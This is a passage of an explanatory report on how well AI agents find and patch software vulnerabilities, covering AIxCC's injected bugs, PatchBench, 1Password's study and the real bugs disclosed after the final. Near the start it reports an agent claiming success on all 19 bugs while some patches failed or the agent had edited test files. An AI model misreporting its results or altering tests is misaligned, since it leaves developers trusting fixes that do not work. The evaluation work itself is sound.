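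A patch counted as correct if it stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests. Experts did not review the patches. Claude Code produced passing patches for 16 of the 19 bugs, or 84%. The older Claude Code had done so for the same share of bugs in the first laboratory test, and experts then rejected more than a third of those patches. The two sets of bugs differ somewhat, since some of the 19 came from ZooKeeper, which was not in the scored round, but the new result is not evidence that Claude Code repaired 84% of the bugs correctly.

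Claude Code reported success on all 19. Xu and colleagues reran the tests and found three cases where the patched program failed or the agent had changed the test files. One of Claude Code's failures involved an infinite loop in ZooKeeper code that counted the colons in a server address. The code restarted its search from the beginning each time, so it kept finding the same colon. Claude Code stopped after its first change without testing it thoroughly. A team of agents using GPT-5 fixed the loop by starting each search after the previous colon.

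### When the fault is far from the crash

Most of the bugs the laboratory agents fixed had their cause near the crash. *Prism* (2026) describes a patching system that repaired 77 of 92 AIxCC vulnerabilities. It repaired 64 of the 71 (90%) where the code that needed changing appeared in the stack trace, and 13 of the 21 (62%) where it did not.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the harder kind of bug, whose repair lies outside the functions in the stack trace. Its 213 tasks in C and C++ are based on old bugs in open-source software. The researchers moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, because models may remember published repairs. On an existing set of 300 known bugs, about a quarter of agents' patches had been nearly identical to the developers' own.

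A bug in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, illustrates the difficulty. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. Because of one wrong number, it sometimes didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as an array and crashed. The developers corrected the number in the compiler, but an agent added a check where the crash happened. With that patch, similar calls could still crash, and if the first argument happened to be an array, the program would silently use the wrong data.

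To catch such patches, Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to generate many more inputs that trigger each bug, along with harmless inputs. A patch had to stop every crash, pass the project's tests, and leave the program producing the same output on the harmless inputs as a version with a carefully checked repair. Averaged over 11 agents, 83% of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45% met all the requirements.

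Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 59% of the tasks. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per task added only about two percentage points, and no agent solved the hardest 67 of the 213 tasks. As in Team Atlanta's experiment, checking only whether a patch stopped the original crash hid most of the difference between models. When both models ran in the same agent, GPT-5 stopped 96% of the original crashes but solved 42% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98% and solved 58%.

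The test included the top three AIxCC systems, updated with 2026 models. Atlantis solved 48% of the tasks, Buttercup 43% and RoboDuck 30%, all below the leading general-purpose agents. Shen and colleagues think the systems' designs, which were made for the contest, limit newer models. For example, one of Atlantis's patching agents can change only one function per patch, a restriction that made more sense when models planned poorly. Buttercup failed to find the relevant code in almost a quarter of the tasks, and RoboDuck stopped if it couldn't apply a patch.

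These results don't necessarily contradict the laboratory re-run. The contest systems repaired 16 bugs there that neither agent could, but that was the combined total for seven systems. Atlantis alone had 31 correct patches in the final, some of them for real bugs, while Claude Code repaired 33 injected bugs in the laboratory after receiving every PoV. So even in 2025, a general-purpose agent was probably about as good as the best contest system at writing patches, once somebody had proved the bug existed. The contest systems' extra components were more useful for finding bugs and rejecting bad patches.

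### The 26% result and how far to trust it

The lowest success rate comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities that had become public between March and May 2026, choosing bugs whose official fixes were complicated. One was "Copy Fail", a Linux flaw that lets an ordinary user take control of a machine. The others were in Chrome, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI.

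Each model made 540 attempts at each bug, under three sets of working conditions and with nine prompts. Some prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the repair, as a mistaken developer might. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model tried to look up the official patch.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of the remaining patches were clean repairs. Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but changed the program's behaviour. The other 53.9% left it open, added a new one or did both. TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that nearly all of this last group, 49.3% of all patches, failed to close every route to the vulnerability.

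Wrong information in the prompt explains only part of the low rate. The share of clean repairs rose to just 31% with carefully checked guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance. More than a third of the patches that removed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, for instance, user input could reach a component that ran it as code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the safe repair.

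The grading is the study's weak point. The same two models that wrote the patches also graded them, and the researchers averaged their grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post by an openly hostile critic, quotes a later part of the paper as reporting that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

According to the same post, the Linux developers' first repair for Copy Fail contained a small counting error, which they corrected in the next change. The models repeated this error in 248 of their 783 patches, but the graders noticed it in only 24. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%. So the graders were too lenient in this case, and the true rate of clean repairs may be lower than 26%. However, human experts also got this repair wrong the first time,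 and the study has no human success rate to compare with the models'.

The table puts the main results side by side. The figures for Team Atlanta's test are approximate.

| Test | Bugs | Passed basic checks | Judged correct | Judge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| MultiRetrieval, 2025 model | 63 injected | 90% | 49% | Experts |
| Claude Code, 2025 model | 63 injected | 84% | 52% | Experts |
| Best agents, February 2026 | 63 injected | 89% | 71% | Experts |
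| Claude Code in Xu and colleagues | 19 injected | 84% | – | – |
| Codex in *PatchBench* | 213 adapted | 97% | 59% | Automatic comparison |
| 1Password, both models | 6 real | – | 26% | The models tested |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because they use the same bugs and similar expert review. The basic checks also differ, since the 97% in *PatchBench* means only that the original crash stopped, while the other evaluations also required the program to pass its own tests.

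1Password's test was harder, which helps explain why its rate was 26% rather than 71% even though it used newer models. Most of the contest bugs needed only small fixes, and the agents always received a working PoV and the results of failed attempts. 1Password picked bugs with several routes to the same flaw, and in some of its runs the model had only one try. The 71% rate for injected bugs is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent will repair a complicated vulnerability in real software.

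Reviewing the patches cost far more than writing them. In the first laboratory test, Claude Code's patches cost $119.53 in model fees and took one person a week to review. Team Atlanta ran each of its ten combinations only once because checking the results took so much work. *PatchBench* automates much of that work, but it needs a correct repair to compare with, and a maintainer facing a new bug doesn't have one. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the unpatched one instead, but this can wrongly reject a patch when the correct repair should change what the program does.

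## How the injected bugs were made and how they differ from real ones

In the laboratory tests, the organisers could grade every attempt because they knew where each injected bug was and had an input that triggered it, whereas no one has this information for every bug in ordinary software.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University told R&D World that researchers can judge a bug finder only on programs where they have set the number of bugs themselves. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues blamed a shortage of test programs with known bugs for holding back research on automatic bug-finding, and built a tool to produce them. LAVA runs a program on a sample input and tracks where each byte goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, then adds code later on the same execution path to corrupt memory if those bytes have a particular value. It then checks that this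 value causes a crash and that ordinary inputs don't.

Researchers can also test tools on bugs that people have already found and fixed. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, mention Magma, a hand-made collection of such bugs, but point out that these collections are small and may favour the techniques that found the bugs. Language models add another problem, because their training data may include both the bug report and the fix.

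### How the organisers wrote the bugs

AIxCC's organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand. According to Zhang and colleagues, they took ideas from publicly known vulnerabilities but wrote new code, so that models could not rely on memorised answers. A small number of the 63 vulnerabilities labelled "injected" were real bugs that the organisers had come across while preparing the challenges, or that OSS-Fuzz had found but nobody had yet reported.

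Before the results came out, Trail of Bits had described the bugs differently, saying they were often real past vulnerabilities that the organisers had put back. Zhang and colleagues' account is more reliable because they had the organisers' own data, while Trail of Bits could not yet have seen the challenges.

At least one challenge, however, came close to repeating a known vulnerability. Most of the challenges use code from late 2024 or 2025, but the one based on Log4j starts from a copy dated July 2013. That summer, the project added the lookup feature behind Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability made public in 2021, and the challenge's bug was in the same kind of feature. Any 2025 model would have been trained on a lot of text about Log4Shell, so the protection against memorised answers was weak. The repair evidently still wasn't easy, since many of the agents in Team Atlanta's 2026 test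 got it wrong.

DARPA said in its scoring guide that the injected vulnerabilities would "mimic real-world issues" and that the organisers might also add new features to the software. Adding a feature is a convenient way to plant a bug, because the organisers can decide exactly what an attacker must do to reach it. It also makes the bug less like an ordinary programming mistake.

### Six bugs in curl

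The clearest examples are in curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, looked up the organisers' changes to curl and described them in *AIxCC curl details* on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

Three of the six bugs were in code added to support network protocols that don't exist, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl" (sic). If a server sent certain replies, the code dereferenced a null pointer and crashed. Stenberg called one of these bugs "rather crude" and noticed that the other two were nearly the same.

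Another bug was in code that the organisers had added to read the `X-Powered-By` header, which a web server can use to name the software it runs. The code copied the header's value into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. This is the same mistake as in the music-file example, and a real developer could easily make it here.

The fifth bug was in a new login method for DICT, a protocol for looking up words in dictionaries. The new code passed text to a curl function that treats its input as a format string, a template in which codes such as `%s` stand for values to be filled in. An attacker who controls the template can add codes for values that the program never supplied, and the function will read whatever is in memory instead. Some codes can also make it write to memory.

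The sixth bug was the subtlest. The code used the current second to look up an entry in a list of 60, numbered 0 to 59. Clocks occasionally add a leap second, numbered 60, which makes the code go past the end of the list. The organisers deliberately paired an easy bug with a difficult one, according to their notes on the challenge, AIxCC's *Dictionaries and leap seconds*.

Stenberg thought the bugs were all fairly straightforward and not deeply hidden. Writing later in 2025, he suspected that many tools could find them by then, and he suggested that future competitions use harder bugs. He said he hadn't looked much at the other projects. He had heard that the general idea was to put old vulnerabilities back, and didn't know why the organisers hadn't done so for curl.

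A fifth curl challenge puzzled him because the contest's website listed it as having no vulnerabilities. According to Zhang and colleagues' data, it was listed that way because it was one of the challenges without an injected bug. Its code change was 51,469 lines long.

### Seeing a flaw and proving it

No system triggered either of two bugs that Stenberg considered straightforward. Both were in the invented protocols. One required the attacker to undo a series of XOR operations and bit shifts, which are simple ways of scrambling data. The other used AES, a standard encryption method, and Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary text.

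An invented fragment of C shows how a bug can be obvious and still be hard to trigger:

```c
char *msg = aes_decrypt(base64_decode(reply), key);
if (strcmp(msg, "open sesame") == 0)
    *(int *)0 = 1;      /* write to a null pointer */
```

The last line will obviously crash the program, but to reach it an attacker must encrypt "open sesame" with the right key and settings and then convert the result to Base64. If one setting is wrong, the message decrypts to nonsense and the program carries on normally. That attempt looks no better than a random guess, so it gives a fuzzer or a model little information.

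A model can write a script that does the encryption, but it still has to work out every step from the source code and reverse the steps in the right order. Zhang and colleagues think that small errors accumulated, and suggest that tools for checking each step could help. For instance, a system could run the program's own decryption code on each attempt and check the output.

The breakdowns described earlier probably don't explain these misses, because the curl challenges came in the second phase, before Buttercup and RoboDuck stalled. The logs are too incomplete to show whether any system flagged either bug as a possible vulnerability but failed to trigger it.

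The organisers planned this range of difficulty. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V3*, the notes for the challenge with the XOR bug, describes the three protocol bugs as successively harder versions of an earlier one, which needed a single fixed reply from the server. The easiest of the three in the final needed four. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V2* rates that bug as medium difficulty, and the organisers rated the XOR version as hard.

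The systems triggered the version that needed four replies but neither of the harder two. The underlying fault was always a null pointer, so the results show fairly precisely where the systems of 2025 got stuck. They could carry on a short exchange with a program but couldn't get through its scrambling or encryption. Real bugs rarely come in a graded series like this, and being able to construct one is one of the better reasons to write bugs by hand.

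The organisers also used other challenges to test specific skills. AIxCC's *Very Normal, Everything Is Fine V4 + XHTTPwned* describes one that combined the AES bug with the unrelated header overflow to see whether a system could handle two problems in one code change.

Zhang and colleagues found that three systems patched some of the five similar overflows in shadowsocks-libev without triggering them. Two of the three could write a patch only when they had a PoV, so their models apparently started from an overflow that the system had triggered, found the same mistake elsewhere in the function and fixed it there too.

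Stenberg's judgement and the contest results are therefore compatible. He was judging how easy the faults were to see, while the systems also had to produce an input that reached them. A maintainer who only wants suspicious code pointed out might be happy with a tool that would have scored nothing for discovery on those two bugs.

### Bugs that survived and bugs that never had to

Any real bug left in a well-tested program is one its fuzzers have missed, but an injected bug has not been through that test, even if the program has been fuzzed for years.

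Suppose a program starts with 100 bugs, 90 easy and ten hard. Each month, a fuzzer has a 50% chance of finding each easy bug and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. After two years, almost certainly no easy bugs are left, but on average about eight of the hard ones are. A new tool that finds every easy bug and no hard ones would have found 90% of the bugs at the start, but would now almost certainly find none. If somebody injects another 90 easy bugs and ten hard ones, the tool will score about 90% again, even though it can't find the hard bugs that survived the fuzzing.

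The numbers are invented, but Bundt and colleagues observed something similar. They ran eight fuzzers on programs containing injected bugs, most of them from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that used LAVA. The experiments took more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found most of the injected bugs in many of the programs, but none of the 50 or more real bugs that people had already reported in the same programs.

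The experiment's setup makes the result less damning. Most of the real bugs were visible only with AddressSanitizer, which the researchers had not switched on. No input could have triggered any of the 17 known bugs in tcpdump, a program for inspecting network traffic, because they needed command-line options that the experiment didn't use. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in `file`, a program that identifies file types.

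The researchers also got stronger evidence by measuring where the bugs were. They defined each program's "main path" as the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from that path. LAVA tends to produce this pattern because it inserts bugs along a route a sample input has already taken.

The real bugs were often much further away. In SQLite, inputs that triggered the known bugs passed through 10,454 blocks of code, and the fuzzers never reached 34% of those blocks. In `file`, they missed only 13 of 1,831 blocks, but an input had to get through at least two functions off the main path to trigger either of the two bugs that didn't need AddressSanitizer. Bundt and colleagues point out that OSS-Fuzz had been testing `file` for years, so the easy bugs were probably gone.

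How much of this applies to AIxCC is uncertain. The organisers wrote their bugs by hand, and many required a valid file format or several steps of reasoning, unlike LAVA's simple triggers. Bundt and colleagues found that hand-injected bugs were about as hard to find as those from the improved version of LAVA, but they had only four hand-injected bugs, all in one tiny program. A plain fuzzer found 34 of the 63 AIxCC bugs in the laboratory re-run, which suggests that about half of them were also easy to find.

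The survival argument also applies less to new code, because a mistake that a developer made yesterday hasn't survived any testing either. In a delta-scan challenge, a system checks a change as it enters the project, so a fresh bug is a reasonable stand-in for the bugs it would encounter in practice. The argument is much stronger against the full-scan challenges, in which systems had to search all of an old codebase for freshly injected bugs. A good full-scan result is poor evidence that the same system would find bugs that years of fuzzing have missed in that code.

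A bug that has survived testing isn't necessarily hard to find, either. The experiment missed the tcpdump bugs because of its set-up. A system that changes the set-up might quickly find a real bug that is in code no harness reaches, or that causes an error the usual sanitizers don't check for.

AIxCC's injected bugs could not stay hidden in this way, because the organisers made sure that every one was reachable from at least one supplied harness. Curl alone came with 17 harnesses. The injected bugs covered 34 standard categories of weakness, but under the scoring rules each had to cause a crash or a similar detectable failure. The final therefore tested systems on the kinds of bugs that automatic checking detects well.

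### Failing is more informative than succeeding

Software testers have long used injected bugs to evaluate their tests. In mutation analysis, they make many small faulty changes to a program and count how many its tests catch. The reasoning, as Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, is that tests that miss the artificial bugs will probably miss real ones too.

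The reverse doesn't follow, because a tool may score much higher on injected bugs by using a method that barely helps it find real ones. Many LAVA bugs trigger when four bytes of the input match a constant in the program. Bundt and colleagues found that AFL, a popular fuzzer, caught only 15 of 861 such bugs in a day. When they extracted the constants from each compiled program and gave them to the fuzzer as a dictionary, it found 655.

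Failures in AIxCC are probably a better guide than successes to how systems would perform on real software. A system that couldn't get past AES in an invented protocol would probably also struggle with a real program that encrypts its messages. But when a system found a crude null pointer bug, it might have done so because the bug was crude.

Bundt and colleagues still thought researchers should use injected bugs, because they take little effort to produce and make tools easy to compare. They recommended making the bugs more like real ones by using triggers that depend on several parts of the input and placing the bugs further from well-tested code. AIxCC's organisers used such triggers in many of their harder challenges, which meant writing each bug by hand.

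### Clues that real bugs don't have

Some of the AIxCC bugs were recognisable as contest bugs. Zhang and colleagues identify three backdoors, in curl, systemd and Commons Compress, that contained the word "flag". In capture-the-flag hacking competitions, a flag is the secret text players must find. According to AIxCC's notes, these competitions inspired the invented curl protocols. A model trained on thousands of write-ups from such events could easily associate the word with a planted weakness.

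This can't have affected the overall discovery rate much. Five bugs have an obvious mark of this sort, counting the two other bugs in curl's invented protocols, and the systems missed two of the five. Without these five, the systems would have found at least 51 of the remaining 58, or 88%, compared with 86% of the full set. Less obvious clues, such as an unusual coding style, are harder to rule out.

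Models might also recognise code that doesn't belong in a well-known project. DARPA's rules forbade teams to compare a challenge with the public original, use authorship detection to pick out the organisers' code, or train a model as a lookup table of bugs. But a general-purpose model has been trained on much of the public original. It could flag "totallyfineprotocl" simply because curl has never had such a protocol, without anyone breaking the rules.

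Recognising planted code would have been little help in the delta-scan challenges, because the organisers gave the systems the changed code. Of the 33 full-scan bugs, 15 were in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, where the organisers had made most of the bugs easy enough for plain fuzzing to find. Recognition would have helped most with the other 18, 13 of which were in PDFBox and POI. The systems did badly on many of these 13, so if models did recognise planted code, it didn't help them much.

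Unfamiliar code is also a weak clue to a planted bug in a project that changes constantly. The organisers' copies of PDFBox and POI dated from June 2025. The training data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the first laboratory tests, ended eight months earlier, so it would have lacked the ordinary changes made in between as well as the planted bugs.

A model could still be flagging injected code because it is unfamiliar. A direct test would be to add both harmless and faulty invented features to a program and count how often the model suspected each kind. If it suspected both equally often, it would be reacting to the unfamiliar code and not to the bugs.

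The size of a code change was a much better clue. In Zhang and colleagues' list of challenges, 27 of the 32 delta-scan changes contained an injected bug, and the longest of those was 1,407 lines. The five changes without one ranged from 3,232 lines to more than a million. A cutoff of 2,000 lines would have correctly separated the changes with injected bugs from those without in all 32 cases, with no need to read the code.

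Unlike in real projects, every small change in the final was faulty. The final therefore never tested whether a system could look at a small, harmless change and leave it alone. Assuming that a small change was faulty would have earned no points by itself, because a system still had to produce a PoV or a patch. The size of the small changes was realistic, since changes of a few hundred lines are common in real projects. A model could also read a whole change of that size closely, which is much harder with 50,000 lines.

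### When almost nothing is faulty

In the final, 84% of the delta-scan changes contained an injected bug, whereas very few changes in ordinary development introduce an exploitable vulnerability. This difference matters a great deal for any tool that relies on judgement alone.

Take an invented reviewer, human or machine, that flags 80% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The share of its warnings that are right depends on how many items are faulty to begin with:

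share right = 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p))

Here p is the proportion of items that are faulty. The table shows the result for 10,000 items.

| Faulty items | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 84% | 6,720 | 80 | 99% |
| 60% | 4,800 | 200 | 96% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. It looks excellent when 60% of the items are faulty, but when only 1% are faulty, six out of seven of its warnings are false, and a maintainer would soon stop reading them.

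The 60% row is close to the final's SARIF task, in which eight of the 13 reports were correct. The last row resembles the output of RoboDuck's static analyser, if Theori was right that about 99.9% of the warnings were false positives. A system's record on the 13 SARIF reports is therefore a poor guide to how many of its verdicts would be right on an analyser's ordinary output.

Stenberg suspected that the real difficulty for the teams was how many other possible problems their tools would report. One company's tool, ZeroPath, had recently given the curl project a list of more than 600 potential issues. Someone has to sort the correct reports from the wrong ones.

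A reproducible PoV avoids most of this problem. The input has to crash the program, so a wrong suspicion produces no PoV, no matter how many suspicions the system starts with. In the formula, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.05 to almost zero, so nearly every remaining warning is right whether 60% or 0.1% of the items are faulty.

The search is still expensive when real bugs are rare. For each real bug, a system has to investigate about one warning in the 60% row, seven in the 1% row, and 63 in the last row. If each investigation cost $4.25, as RoboDuck's successful search in FreeRDP did, the cost per real bug in those rows would be about $4, $31, and $270. These estimates are low, because a failed search often runs until it reaches its spending limit and some real bugs never yield a PoV.

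Requiring a PoV reduces false alarms but causes some real bugs to be missed. It would have spared a maintainer hundreds of doubtful warnings about curl, but it would also have kept the two bugs behind the scrambling and encryption from being reported, even if a model had described them perfectly.

A PoV also does not show whether a crash matters. In a later post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl that came with inputs to reproduce them. The project still had to assess each one, and it closes a report with severity "NONE" if it decides there is no vulnerability.

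## Real vulnerabilities found during the final

The seven systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, which earned the same points as injected ones. These bugs are the closest thing the final had to a test on ordinary software, because the organisers did not set their difficulty.

### Three different totals

DARPA announced 18 real vulnerabilities in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25, using the organisers' database. In *Hack to the Future*, Helen Woeste counts 27. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which handled the reports to the affected projects.

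| Count | Total | In C | In Java | Patched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DARPA, August 2025 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Woeste | 27 | – | – | – |

None of the three accounts explains why the counts differ. DARPA published its count only weeks after the round, and Carney warned in the slides that more information would follow once disclosure was complete. The organisers also had to judge which crashes had the same cause, and a later review could easily split one bug into two. Woeste's 27 are "candidate" issues put forward for disclosure, including some that the projects later rejected. The figure of 25 is the most useful because Zhang and colleagues list each bug with its project.

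Developers had found at least one of these bugs themselves. DARPA's announcement mentions a C bug that maintainers had discovered and patched in parallel. This is probably the C bug in systemd that Carney's slides label a "replay". The organisers had copied systemd's code in December 2024, more than six months before the final, so its developers had plenty of time to find the bug.

The systems patched 48% of the real bugs in Zhang and colleagues' list, compared with 80% of the injected bugs they found. According to Carney's August 2025 slides and CyberScoop, all 11 patches were in Java. Three of the 11 came without a PoV. Team Atlanta credits RoboDuck with three correct patches without PoVs, so these may be the same three.

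The zero for C is hard to reconcile with DARPA's statement that every team found a real vulnerability. In the whole final, Lacrosse scored for only one PoV, which was in a C project, and for a patch that it correctly bundled with that PoV. If the PoV was for a real bug, then Lacrosse patched a real bug in C, and that patch could be the twelfth in the later count. Otherwise, the real vulnerability that Lacrosse found earned no points.

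### The challenges with nothing planted

Zhang and colleagues' text counts eight challenges that had no injected bug and served only as a search for real ones, but their own list has 12. Seven were full scans:

- OpenSSL, an encryption library
- nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic
- jsoup, which reads web pages
- HertzBeat, which monitors servers
- dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images
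- healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts health records

The other five were large code changes in curl, FreeRDP, libavif, Little CMS (a colour management library) and Mongoose.

The systems had no information about which challenges were empty. They found two real bugs in the 12 empty challenges, one in HertzBeat and one in healthcare-data-harmonization. They found none in OpenSSL, which has 909,000 lines of code and 30 harnesses, or in nDPI, which has 55 harnesses. They also found none in the five code changes, even though the changes were large.

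The other 23 real bugs were all in challenges that also had injected ones. Among the full scans, the systems found real bugs in seven of the nine challenges with injected bugs but only two of the seven without. With so few challenges, the difference could be due to which projects the organisers chose to modify, but their changes may also have created bugs by accident or exposed old ones.

### What kinds of bugs they were

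The table gives Zhang and colleagues' count for each project, along with the date of the code the organisers copied.

| Project | Harnesses | Code copied | Real bugs | Kinds of failure |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| PDFBox | 6 | June 2025 | 9 | Includes stack overflows and running out of memory |
| Apache POI | 17 | June 2025 | 4 | Includes running out of memory |
| curl | 17 | December 2024 | 3 | Heap buffer overflow, abort, segmentation fault |
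| shadowsocks-libev | 1 | January 2025 | 3 | Signed integer overflows |
| Little CMS | 15 | May 2025 | 1 | Signed integer overflow |
| systemd | 47 | December 2024 | 1 | Abort |
| Wireshark | 47 | March 2025 | 1 | Stack buffer overflow |
| Mongoose | 1 | February 2025 | 1 | Memory leak |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | 1 | June 2025 | 1 | Stack overflow |
| HertzBeat | 1 | June 2025 | 1 | Out of memory |

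At least ten of the 15 Java bugs were stack overflows or out-of-memory errors. A stack overflow in Java is much less dangerous than the buffer overflow in the music-file example. It usually happens when a function calls itself too many times, for instance while reading a document with thousands of nested parts. Java stops with an error before the program can overwrite anything. An attacker could use such a document to crash a service but not to take over the machine.

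Four of the ten C bugs were signed integer overflows. The C standard doesn't define what happens after an overflow of this kind, and the consequences depend on how the program uses the result. A wrong colour value may be harmless, but a wrong buffer length can lead to memory corruption.

The buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark are the most likely to be serious, along with curl's segmentation fault, a crash that occurs when a program tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. The type of crash doesn't establish how severe a bug is, though, and Zhang and colleagues give no severity ratings. They deliberately left out the details of the bugs because some remained unpatched.

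### Real bugs in code the organisers had changed

All three curl bugs came from a single delta-scan challenge, for which the organisers had written a 657-line change that added a new login method for the DICT protocol. Under DARPA's delta-scan rule, the bugs could score only if they depended on that change.

The organisers may have accidentally introduced the three bugs in the new code, in which case the bugs never existed in the curl that people use. Or the new code may have let inputs reach faults already in curl. Woeste includes curl among the affected projects, which suggests that at least one fault was in the real program. Even so, these three bugs are poor evidence that the systems could find flaws in curl as its developers had left it. The same doubt applies to at least three of the nine PDFBox bugs, which also came from a delta-scan challenge.

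Conversely, one PDFBox bug that the contest counted as injected presumably resembled a real flaw. AIxCC's *Lemon Aquarium*, the notes for that bug, describes a tiny file that makes the program reserve 2 GB of memory while reading a font. The organisers had added a deliberately faulty check on the size. The real PDFBox had no check there at all, so its users were probably exposed to much the same problem.

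### From a crash to a bug report

OpenSSF asked OSTIF to manage the disclosures, and OSTIF hired Ada Logics, a company with long experience fuzzing open-source software. Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates with help from the teams and from Kudu Dynamics, the contest's organiser. Woeste explains that maintainers were already receiving large numbers of low-quality reports, so everyone wanted to verify each bug before contacting a project. Several reports included a patch that one of the systems had written.

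A success rate of 27 out of 27 shows how well the PoV requirement works as a filter. Nobody had to argue about whether the programs really failed. Several of the failures still didn't lead to a new security fix:

- Developers had already fixed some of the bugs by the time Ada Logics reproduced them.
- OSS-Fuzz had already found one, but the project had not fixed it.
- Some fell outside the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to prevent.

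Apache POI is Woeste's example of the last problem. POI's developers tell users in its threat model to "Expect any type of Exception when processing documents". An exception is how a Java program reports an error. The developers expect the application that opened the file to handle the exception, so they don't regard a file that only causes one as a security problem. Under the contest's rules, a team could earn points for submitting the same file as a PoV and several more for a patch.

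Woeste doesn't say how many of the 27 had each outcome, so readers can't calculate an acceptance rate from her account. She names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. These account for only ten of the 25 bugs in Zhang and colleagues' list. The other 15 were in PDFBox, POI, systemd and Wireshark. Woeste leaves POI out of the six even though she discusses its bugs, so she may have named only the projects where maintainers accepted a report. If so, maintainers considered fewer than half of the real vulnerabilities theirs to fix.

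Some fixes arrived before the reports. Woeste thinks many of these came about because people from AIxCC had given the projects the contest's harnesses before the checking was finished, and testing with those harnesses turned up the same bugs. If she is right, the new harness was the important step in finding those bugs, and ordinary fuzzing was enough after that. This fits the laboratory test, in which a plain fuzzer found more than half of the injected bugs once it had a suitable harness.

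Disclosure was much slower than discovery. The systems spent at most 12 hours on each project. In late October 2025, more than three months after the round, Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he was still waiting for details of some of the scans of curl. For a maintainer, the wait for a person to explain a bug after a machine finds it may matter more than the 45 minutes DARPA reports for writing a patch.

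### What maintainers accept as a vulnerability

Before maintainers call a reproducible crash a vulnerability, they need to know whether an attacker could supply the input in practice, what the attacker would gain, and whether the project had promised to prevent it.

In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg describes a later report that correctly identified a flaw in curl's support for an old login method, Kerberos over FTP. The project didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier for a vulnerability, because another fault stopped the code from working, so nobody could reach the flaw. The developers removed the whole feature anyway. The report improved curl's security, but a count of accepted vulnerabilities would not include it.

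The other case involved Mythos, a model from Anthropic. According to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, the model reported five findings, which the curl team needed a few hours to sort out. One was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

Based on the final, Woeste similarly suggests that systems should read a project's documentation and discard findings that its maintainers wouldn't treat as security problems. For POI, reading one sentence would have been enough. Teams had no reason to build this step for the contest because it would have lowered their scores.

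It would also carry a risk, because a library's users may not have read the threat model that records what its maintainers have decided to take responsibility for. A hospital system that uses POI without handling the exceptions will still crash on a malicious file.

### Whether heavily tested code yielded less

If years of fuzzing remove the easy bugs from a program, the systems should have found fewer real bugs in long-tested projects than in new ones. A proper test would need the date each project joined OSS-Fuzz, which Zhang and colleagues' tables don't include. Zhang and colleagues also don't identify the projects that joined specially for the contest. No project can have had more than about nine years of OSS-Fuzz testing, because the service began in 2016.

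The number of harnesses can serve as a crude measure of how much attention a project has had. The systems found real bugs at about the same rate in projects with a single harness (four of eight) and in projects with ten or more (five of nine). A single harness doesn't always mean a project has had little attention, though, since some small programs need only one.

Curl is the clearest example of a heavily tested project. Its developers run OSS-Fuzz and several static analysers continuously and deal with every warning. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg quotes a report by Mythos that calls curl "one of the most fuzzed and audited C codebases in existence". But all five curl challenges in the final were delta scans, so the systems didn't have to search curl's existing code for old bugs. The three real bugs found in curl therefore aren't evidence for or against the idea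 that testing had left little to find.

The nine full scans in C are a better test. Those codebases had about 7.4 million lines, most of them in Wireshark. Seven systems found seven real bugs in them. Four were signed integer overflows, one was a memory leak, and one was the abort in systemd, which its developers had probably found already. The seventh, the overflow in Wireshark, was the only obvious case of memory corruption. The organisers had also injected 20 bugs into the nine codebases, many of them easy enough for plain fuzzing to find.

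PDFBox and POI, by contrast, supplied more than half of the real bugs, although both are mature and widely used. The weaknesses that held back the laboratory fuzzer on Java may also have kept OSS-Fuzz from finding these bugs. The POI maintainers' attitude to exceptions suggests another reason the bugs remained. Maintainers have little incentive to fix a type of failure they don't consider their problem, so later tools can still find it.

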